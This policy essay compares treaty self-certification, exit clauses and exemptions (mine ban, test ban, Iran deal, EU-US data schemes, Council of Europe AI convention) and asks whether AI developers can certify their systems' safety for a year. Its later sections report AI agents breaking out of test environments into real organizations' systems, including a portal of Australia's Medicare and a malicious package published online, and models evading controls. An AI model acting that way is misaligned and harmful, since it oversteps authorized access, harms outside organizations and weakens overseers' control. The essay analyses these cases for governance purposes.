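| Mine Ban Convention | mines held, mined land and clearance, yearly | each member state | other members and campaign groups | six months' notice, but no exit during a war |
| US test-ban safeguards | condition of American warheads, yearly | secretaries of defense and energy | the experts who advise them | failure to certify could lead to withdrawal |
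| US law on the Iran deal | Iran's conduct and American interests, every 90 days | the US president | inspectors, on Iran's conduct only | refusal lets Congress restore sanctions quickly |
| Transatlantic data schemes | a company's handling of European data, yearly | the company | US regulators | exemption for national security |
| Council of Europe AI convention | steps taken to apply the convention, within two years and then periodically | each party | the parties' conference and national oversight bodies | exemptions for security and defence, and exit on just over three months' notice |

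### Five states that left the mine ban openly

Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Under Article 7, they must report to the UN Secretary-General by 30 April each year on the previous calendar year. Each report must cover how many mines of each type the state still holds, how many it has destroyed, which areas are mined and any mines it keeps for training deminers, so others can compare the figures over time. Finland kept more than 12,000 mines for this purpose, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

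A state can use these reports to admit its own failures. Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their 2008 deadlines for destroying their stockpiles, and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, but all four kept declaring the mines they had failed to destroy. A's certificate permits only one answer, so a state can't use it to admit a failure.

However, many members have gone years without sending an update, and the convention sets no penalty for this. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) counted 166 members, of which 114 still had obligations to fulfil and three had not yet filed a first report.

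The convention has no inspectorate either. A member that doubts another's compliance can send a formal request for clarification, which the other must answer within 28 days, and the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. A committee of five members also considers "objectively and informally" whether a concern is potentially credible, according to the Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025). Cambodia sat on that committee in 2025, the year Thailand accused it of laying new mines along their border. Cambodia denies this. The campaigners who publish the annual *Landmine Monitor* still listed the reports as unconfirmed in November 2026, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

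These campaigners do much of what inspectors do under other treaties. Yemen declared its stockpile destroyed in 2002, but its Republican Guard laid mines near the capital in 2011. The government admitted a violation in 2013, after journalists and campaigners published evidence. Mines injure people and stay in the ground for years, so outsiders have a fair chance of finding them. Outsiders would be much less likely to find a model that one of A's developers had trained without safeguards and never released.

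In 2025 five members decided to leave the convention so that they could have landmines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The convention requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons and then wait six months. All five states border Russia, and they cited the "security situation in our region", as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. By 20 February 2026 they had all left, the first members to do so. Lebanon joined at around the same time, bringing the membership to 162.

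Supporters of exit clauses hope that states will behave like this. None of the five is known to have hidden mines while it was a member, which fits the model's prediction that a state will leave openly if leaving is worth more to it than cheating. Their ministers and parliaments had argued for withdrawal in public for months before giving notice, so the other members had plenty of warning. The National reports that Finland plans to begin producing a million mines in 2028, more than two years after its notice, and that Poland intended to start acquiring almost 15 million in 2026.

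But the five had reasons to be open that A might not have. They wanted mines partly to deter a Russian invasion, which works only if Russia knows about the mines. They also needed their parliaments to approve the policy and pay for it. A state that wanted to pull ahead in AI might gain most by keeping its work secret. Six months was a generous notice period for mines because it takes years to rebuild a stockpile, but A could train a frontier model within its three months.

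### An exit that closes in wartime

Under an unusual rule in the Mine Ban Convention, a withdrawing state that is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. Without this rule, a government could leave the ban just when it most wanted to use mines. The convention also allows no reservations, and its members have promised not to use mines "under any circumstances".

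Ukraine could not leave under this rule because Russia had invaded it. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text has no provision for suspension. According to The National, *Landmine Monitor* calls the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has been using and producing mines, including some made with 3D printers and some dropped from drones.

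A state in Ukraine's position would struggle to justify suspension or withdrawal under the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. The rule requires that the change was unforeseen, and the negotiators had written a clause about armed conflict.

The bar on withdrawal did not stop Ukraine, the member that most wanted to leave, from suspending its obligations. It may still have some effect after the war, because Ukraine remains a member and the others can press it to resume those obligations without having to persuade it to join again.

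A similar clause would be riskier for A and B. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably stop complying during a war, whatever the treaty said. Ukraine announced what it was doing, and reporters and campaigners could document mines on a battlefield, but A could ignore the safeguards secretly, and B would have no inspectors to notice. The two states might also disagree about when the clause applied. An invasion is usually obvious, but A might regard a large cyber attack as armed conflict when B did not.

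### A certificate that could trigger withdrawal

President Bill Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and some officials worried that an ageing warhead might develop a fault that only a test could settle. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, announced a "new annual reporting and certification requirement" for the stockpile, along with a plan for what would happen if a weapon failed. The text of the plan, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, has four stages:

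1. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, the head of US Strategic Command and a joint body called the Nuclear Weapons Council give their advice.
2. The secretaries of defense and energy decide whether they still have a high level of confidence in the safety and reliability of each type of weapon they consider critical.
3. If they can no longer certify one of those types, they inform the president.
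4. The president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared to withdraw" under the supreme-interests clause and carry out the necessary tests.

This certificate differs from A's in what it covers. American officials certify that their own weapons work. From this, other countries can learn something about whether the United States is likely to stay in the test ban, which B cannot learn about A from A's certificate, because a state whose weapons have just passed has one fewer reason to leave. They cannot learn whether the United States has secretly broken the ban.

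The United States told other governments about this condition before they agreed to anything. It sent Clinton's statement and a fact sheet on the safeguards to the negotiators in Geneva, as recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 95/08/17 from the Permanent Representative of the United States* (1995). Such an early warning makes a later withdrawal on the stated ground less of a shock and makes other excuses look weaker. Nothing in the plan prevents a president from using those excuses, though, and Clinton did not promise to stay as long as the weapons were certified.

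The secretaries rely on secret information, so foreign governments can't contradict them, but the laboratory directors can, at least in private. Congress put a version of the yearly review into law in 2002 and required each director to say whether a nuclear test was needed. The law also provides for teams of experts who challenge the laboratories' findings. The officials and experts have good reason to be accurate, since their own country would suffer if they vouched for a weapon that didn't work. But a director who wanted to resume testing could set an unreasonably high standard for confidence.

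No failed certificate has triggered this plan. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. By late 2025, nearly thirty years of reviews had produced no recommendation for a nuclear explosion. In October of that year, President Trump announced that he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He blamed foreign testing programmes and did not claim that an American warhead had failed. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The pressure to test therefore came from suspicion of rivals, which the certificate was never meant to address.

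A and B could adapt the idea by stating in advance which events would make them leave, and reporting each January whether any had occurred. A might say that it would reconsider the agreement if a third country trained a model above an agreed compute threshold. B could then watch for that event and would be less surprised if A gave notice of withdrawal.

The report would be less reliable if A had to state whether it wanted to stay in the agreement. Admitting that it was thinking of leaving would give B a reason to prepare for a race, so A might keep sending reassuring answers until it was ready to leave. The American secretaries don't face this problem, because they report to their own president, who needs to know whether the weapons work.

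### Certifying another state's compliance

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required the American president to report on any such deal every 90 days. If the president didn't certify the deal, Congress could use a faster timetable than usual to consider bills restoring sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification*.

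The law required four certifications, which the law firm Steptoe lists in a note to clients. In summary, the president had to certify that:

- Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully" carrying out the agreement.
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had corrected any breach.
- Iran had not taken any action that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
- Suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American national security.

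Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check much of what a president said about Iran's conduct, but not whether sanctions relief was proportionate or vital to American security, because those were political judgements. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) points out that the certification requirements were related to Iran's obligations under the deal but separate from them. A president could therefore decline to certify even if Iran had done everything it promised.

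Trump certified the Iran nuclear deal in April and July 2017, though reluctantly, according to the Arms Control Association. On 13 October he refused, on the formal ground that he could not certify the sanctions relief as proportionate. The Congressional Research Service reports that he also said Iran was "not living up to the spirit of the deal" and complained of its missiles and its support for terrorist groups. On the same day, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal.

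Trump's refusal to certify the Iran deal was neither a violation of it nor a withdrawal from it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran Deal Decertification* (2017). The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under the faster procedure, but Congress did not do so. Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, nearly seven months after he refused to certify it. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and began to exceed them in July 2019.

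Trump had campaigned against the deal and could have left without the certificate, so it did not cause the withdrawal. But having to endorse the deal in public every three months gave him regular occasions to reconsider. Suppose each certificate carries a 5 per cent chance of refusal for reasons unrelated to the other side's conduct. Over five years, all five yearly certificates would go through about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), but all twenty quarterly ones would go through only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Frequent reports are useful when they contain new facts, but they make an agreement less stable if the signer must also declare each time that the agreement is still worthwhile.

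The deal had no formal notice period, but the refusal showed anyone watching in October 2017 that the United States might leave. Iran and the European governments therefore had more than twice as long to prepare as B would have under the model agreement. If the signer finds it uncomfortable to sign, a missing certificate can be a more reliable signal than a signed one, because a government planning to deceive B would sign on time.

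The model agreement requires each state to certify only its own conduct. But B's legislature might also require B's president to certify each year that A is complying and that the agreement still serves B's interests. B could then lose faith in the agreement because of a quarrel with A over trade or territory. To reduce this risk, the legislature could have intelligence officials report on A's compliance every year and have the president review the agreement's value less often, perhaps every five years. A president who disliked the agreement could still withdraw, but would find it harder to present a political decision as a finding about A's compliance.

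### How an exemption undermined the data certificates

European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Since 2000, American companies have been able to receive such data by certifying that they follow a set of privacy principles approved by both sides. The first scheme, Safe Harbor, lasted until 2015. Privacy Shield ran from 2016 to 2020, and the Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. Thousands of companies have taken part, so these schemes provide far more experience of annual self-certification than any arms-control treaty.

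To join, a company publishes a privacy policy that follows the principles, certifies this to the US Department of Commerce and appears on a public list. It must recertify every year. Joining is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can take action against a company that breaks these promises, because doing so deceives the public.

Many early Safe Harbor certificates were poor. In 2008, the Australian consultancy Galexia examined the scheme's list of about 1,600 entries. Only around 1,100 were current, and only about 350 of those companies met a basic requirement on settling disputes. Galexia also found some 200 companies that falsely claimed to belong to the scheme.

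The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. In January 2014 it announced settlements with twelve companies that still claimed to be certified after letting their certificates lapse. A first settlement usually brought no fine, but a company that later broke its terms could be fined.

Most of these cases concerned claims of membership, because anyone can compare a company's website with the public list. It is much harder to find out what a company does with personal data inside its own systems. The FTC did accuse Google, Facebook and Myspace of breaking the principles themselves, but in cases it had opened over wider privacy complaints. A's certificate would have the same problem, because B could easily tell whether it had arrived on time but not whether it was true.

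The current scheme also lets a company withdraw at any time, but the company must continue to protect any data it keeps from its time as a member. If it does so by following the principles, it must confirm this to the Department of Commerce every year. A and B could agree on a similar rule for AI. A state that left could train new models without the safeguards, but would have to keep them on the models it had trained as a member and certify this each January. The FTC can enforce the rule for data, but if A left the AI agreement, B would have only A's certifications to rely on.

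Neither of the first two schemes ended because of false certificates. Safe Harbor let a company set the privacy principles aside as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required. A company could therefore pass Europeans' data to an American intelligence agency and truthfully certify that it had followed the rules. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. The European Court of Justice annulled the approval of Safe Harbor in his case in October 2015.

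Privacy Shield kept a similar exemption and added an ombudsperson to hear complaints about surveillance. In July 2020 the court annulled its approval too, finding that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the court acted in both cases because American surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. The court would have annulled both approvals even if every company on the list had been completely honest.

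For the Data Privacy Framework, the United States tried to limit the exemption itself through a presidential order that restricts surveillance and sets up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that the EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, partly because the review court provides judicial oversight after the data has been collected. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed on 31 October to the court that had annulled the two earlier schemes. The appeal was still pending at the start of 2026.

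Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework vulnerable to political changes in Washington. A president can revoke an earlier president's order. If American law changes, the European Commission can then suspend, amend or repeal its approval, according to IAPP's *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. Companies could therefore lose the benefit of their certificates without having done anything wrong.

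An AI agreement that exempted military models would have the same weakness. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's armed forces are training a frontier model without the safeguards. If A truthfully certifies everything except its military work, B should still put the chance at 30 per cent. B might even raise its estimate, because strict rules for civilian developers would give A a reason to move its riskiest projects to an exempt laboratory.

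The Europeans also had a court that could examine the exemption and end the arrangement, whereas A and B have no such court. They could still limit an exemption when they wrote it. For example, the two states might each declare how many large data centres they reserved for military use and agree on a maximum. B would learn nothing about the models A trained in those centres, but it would have some idea of how much AI development A's certificate left out.

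### A convention on AI with reports, exemptions and an exit

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it doesn't limit how capable AI systems may become. It requires recurring reports and includes two security exemptions and an exit clause.

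Article 24 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to report within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter", on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The parties' conference will decide the form of the report. Each party must also have an independent national body that oversees compliance. The reports will therefore be more detailed than A's certificate, but the convention does not provide for foreign inspectors to check them.

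Article 3 leaves out much of what A and B would worry about:

- A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests.
- Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national-security exemption applies regardless of who carries out the work, so a private company working for an intelligence agency could fall under it. The exemption covers an activity only so far as it relates to national security. If a government used the same system for surveillance and for paying benefits, the convention would still apply to its use for benefits. Exempt activities must also respect international law, including human rights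 law.

These limits help, but each government would be the first to decide whether a system was exempt. The EU will apply the convention mainly through the AI Act, which has its own exclusion for systems used only for national security, according to an EU document on EU Monitor. A frontier model in training would probably fall outside the convention as research, even if no security agency was involved. A state could file a complete and honest report without mentioning any of the systems that most concern its rivals.

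Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the available negotiating documents and concluded that the drafters had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations. Article 35 of the convention also lets a party leave at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so a notice received on 2 February 2028 would take effect on 1 June. With the convention's exemptions, though, a government would rarely need to leave for security reasons.

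The treaty has not attracted members quickly, although supporters of light terms would expect it to. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. Until then, its reporting requirement and withdrawal clause do not apply.

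The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation that governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, while the broad wording does not force them to change much at home. Ratification takes more work and brings less additional credit. It would also bring the parties' conference into operation. The conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the convention, monitor how states applied it and gradually develop shared expectations. Some governments may prefer to avoid even this limited oversight.

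Ordinary procedure also helps explain the slow start. None of the EU's member states is listed separately, so the three ratifications must come from other Council of Europe members, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland, each with its own approval process. Two years is not especially long for a treaty.

Even so, the Mine Ban Convention moved much faster on far stricter terms. It required members to destroy weapons they already had, with no security exemption and no exit during a war, yet it received the forty ratifications it needed within ten months of opening for signature. Many governments were evidently willing to accept a demanding treaty when they cared about its purpose and didn't depend heavily on what it banned. The United States, Russia and China never joined. China also took no part in negotiating the AI convention. Once that convention is in force, the Council of Europe's Committee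 of Ministers may invite China to join, but only if all the parties consent.

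## Whether an AI developer can vouch for its systems for a year

Most of what a government knows about the AI systems in its territory comes from the companies that build them. Critics of self-certification worry that someone will lie, but an honest developer can also be wrong, because months may pass before it discovers what one of its models has done.

### What the signer would have to know

To be sure State A's certificate is true, the official who signs it would need a complete list of the year's frontier models and evidence that each one had working safeguards. The engineers who built and tested the models hold most of that information. It passes from them to a company officer, then to a national regulator and then to the official, and some of it is lost at each step.

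The engineers' own knowledge is incomplete. They can run only a sample of the possible tests, and a model's behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour in use. For some risks, there is no agreed test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines proposals that OpenAI made for US federal law in June 2026, and points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control over a model. The same is true of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. If A's rule covered these risks, engineers could say which tests they had run, but B might not agree that the results showed the model was safe.

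A company officer would probably see a summary of the test results. Suppose a model evaded its controls in 12 of 3,000 tests. The engineers might decide that 10 of the 12 had innocent explanations and report the other two, and a manager might tell the officer that those two had been fixed. Nobody would have lied, but the officer would sign without knowing that there had been 12.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write its own framework for managing catastrophic risks and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years. OpenAI's proposals would allow similar redactions, and Khan calls the permitted categories "broad enough to absorb almost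 anything". Khan suggests that companies also file the full version confidentially with a regulator, which could check whether the public version left out anything important.

The Californian regulator is also separate from the federal officials who would sign an international certificate. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office may show these only to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the information will be anonymized and aggregated. A federal official could not learn from that report which company had an incident.

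A's certificate also covers every developer, so one developer's failure to comply makes it false. Khan estimates that the United States has roughly five frontier developers. If each had a 90 per cent chance of having complied, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all five had complied would be 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, other people can run copies on their own computers. Khan notes that the developer can then no longer observe incidents. The developer could therefore vouch for the model on the day of release, but for little that happened afterwards.

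A would lose less information if each person certified only what they were in a position to know. An engineer could sign for the tests on one model, and a company officer could sign that the company had trained no other frontier models that year. The regulator could confirm that every developer on its list had reported. If B received these narrower statements along with A's certificate and one of them proved false, B could see where the mistake was made.

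### How far models change between signatures

Researchers often measure AI progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the length doubles three times between one January certificate and the next, growing about eightfold. A developer whose models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of the year would have models that could complete tasks lasting a full working day by the end of it.

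An AI system that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and the growth in task length could slow. But even if that length doubled only every eight months, it would nearly triple in a year. A safeguard that worked in February might fail in November because a more capable model can get around it.

The problem is worse for B, which has to rely on each certificate until the next one arrives. The certificate that A signs in January 2028 describes 2027, and B will still be relying on it in December 2028. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold between the start of 2027 and the end of 2028. Some of the tests behind the certificate might then be of models that could do an hour of work, while A's newest models could do a week and a half of work.

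California spreads its requirements over the year. A frontier developer must publish a report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year and send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

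Signing for each model has an advantage, because the statement covers a particular system that engineers have just tested. But the officer would have to sign at launch, when a delay would cost the company most. The developer would also decide for itself whether an update counted as a substantial modification. And a model that the company never released would not need a report, even if its own staff used it for months. The three-monthly summaries help to fill that gap. At the four-month rate, task length would grow by about two-thirds between summaries.

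A yearly statement is still useful, because reports on individual models cannot show that there were no others. A's January certificate could list every frontier model its developers had trained during the year, with the date of each report, and state that the list was complete. If a former employee later described a model missing from the list, B could ask A about that specific model.

### What two companies found out late

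On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests for similar incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, affecting three organizations.

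In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers to find a piece of secret information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached a database. In another it published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

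OpenAI's second case was in Australia. An agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions on its own) was researching medical spending in an internal test when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timetable from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs. The company attributed its further delay in telling the government to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI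 agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| | Anthropic's test breaches | OpenAI's Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | April 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Company had found it | 24 July | by 12 August |
| Company notified those affected | 27 July | 10 September |

Suppose both companies had been required to certify on 1 July that none of their models had broken into anyone's systems that year. By their own accounts, both could have signed sincerely, but their certificates would have been false. By 1 September, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach. An officer who signed then might still have been sincere if nobody had told them about the record, but the company could no longer have claimed ignorance.

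The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age. If A's regulator were equally slow, A could sign a false certificate in January while a correction sat unread in the regulator's inbox.

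Anthropic's review gives some support to the argument that a yearly signature would make people look for problems. The company began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence had already been in its records, in some cases for months. But Anthropic knew what to look for because OpenAI had just described a similar failure. Without that example, an officer preparing a certificate might have asked whether staff had followed the usual testing procedure and found nothing wrong.

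Late discovery also makes frequent certificates less reliable than they seem. Suppose developers always take three months to discover a violation, and violations are spread evenly over the year. If A signs on 15 January for the previous calendar year, it will not know about violations since 15 October, about a fifth of the year's total. If A instead signs every quarter, 15 days after the quarter ends, it will not know about roughly five in six of that quarter's violations. A could wait until April to sign its yearly certificate, but B would then receive older news. A better rule would require A to sign on time and correct the certificate when it learns more. California lets developers amend their incident reports, but the model agreement has no procedure for corrections.

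The breaches might not have made A's certificate false, because A promises only that its developers will not train or deploy frontier models without safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring and filters it normally applies to released models, to measure what the models could do. California's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. Under that definition, A could truthfully certify compliance for a year in which models under test had broken into three organizations. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would probably not have applied either, because such incidents generally involve death, injury, damage of more than a billion dollars or a model that deceives its own developer.

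A and B could close this gap by certifying what happened as well as which safeguards were in place. For example, each could state that, apart from any cases it described, it knew of none in which a developer's model had entered another organization's systems without permission. Limiting the statement to known cases would make it weaker, but an honest official could sign it.

### How companies have treated their own promises

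In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They searched the material each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever it showed that the company had done what it promised.

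The average score was 54 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Scores were worst for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing.

These scores measure compliance only indirectly. Wang and colleagues gave no point where they found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Several signatories develop few models of their own, so the promise about weights was a poor fit for them. But some points were easy to earn. For example, a company could earn one by showing that it advanced AI safety research.

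The results show that outsiders could confirm little. If each of the sixteen companies had signed a one-sentence statement that it had kept its commitments, the companies' own publications would not have fully supported any of those statements. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, followed after perhaps six months by public reports on what each company has done about each one. They want the reports to show whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments, which is close to what Downs and colleagues mean by the depth of a treaty.

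A company can also change its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

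OpenAI made a similar allowance in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These terms resemble a supreme-interests clause, since the company judges whether a rival's behaviour justifies a change. They would cause a problem for A and B if the "agreed safeguards" were simply the ones each developer had adopted. Suppose one of B's developers released a model with weak safeguards. A developer in A could then relax its own rules, and B's other developers might do the same. Both governments could still truthfully certify that their developers had followed their own frameworks, even though safeguards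 had weakened in both countries.

California's law has a milder form of the same weakness. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For a certificate to mean the same thing each year, A and B would have to write the safeguards into the agreement, or at least require each other's consent before weakening them.

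Companies sometimes hold back a product because of their own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had authorized. Critics who see signers as self-interested would not expect a company to give up a planned product because of information that outsiders could not easily have obtained.

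This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face and Medicare when it made the decision. A company might be less cautious in a quieter year, or if a rival were about to overtake it. Postponing a release is also easier than admitting a past violation. OpenAI avoided the harm and gained some credit for caution by shelving the model, but a developer that reports a breach has to accept blame for something it cannot undo.

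### Who would answer for a false certificate

In February 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Readers can compare companies and notice when an answer changes. But nobody inspects the companies and, as under the White House accord, they face no penalty for giving a false answer or leaving the scheme.

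Several governments have gone further:

| Law | Outside check on the developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission can request documents and evaluate models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California (SB 53) | no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
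| Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion under the European law but only $1 million for a first violation in the three American states. The American fine is 0.002 per cent of its turnover, so the risk of bad publicity would probably matter much more to the developer.

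California came close to requiring a certificate much like A's. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an April 2024 version of the bill, would have made developers of covered models certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, with the chief technology officer or someone more senior signing. The Legislature's later text, *California Senate Bill 1047*, would have required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and it added a yearly audit by an outside firm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill, and Anthropic had supported it.

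The law that California passed a year later does not require a yearly certificate, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

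That exception would protect an officer who signed a sincere but false certificate in July 2026, if the officer had made reasonable inquiries. Without such protection, careful people might refuse to sign at all. But a court would have to decide how much checking was reasonable. If reading a summary was enough, the exception would reward officers who avoided difficult questions. The European law is stricter, because the Commission can fine a developer that was merely negligent.

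Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed a law in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

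An audit adds the outside check that A's certificate lacks, but Khan lists several weaknesses in a similar yearly audit in OpenAI's proposals. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete. Few firms are yet qualified to do the work. An auditor in June 2026 might well have approved Anthropic's testing procedures without discovering that the test computers were connected to the internet.

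Khan thinks there are so few frontier developers that the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private auditors. A could then base its certificate on direct knowledge. OpenAI's proposals would require a federal agency to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the agency could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Under that proposal, A could also certify that no model had gone on sale in its territory after failing.

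Even with strong laws, A might be reluctant to punish one of its leading companies. If A's regulator proved that a developer had filed a false statement, doing so could also show that A's certificate to B was false. B might then abandon its own restraint. By punishing the developer, A would have weakened a company it was relying on in the race that followed.

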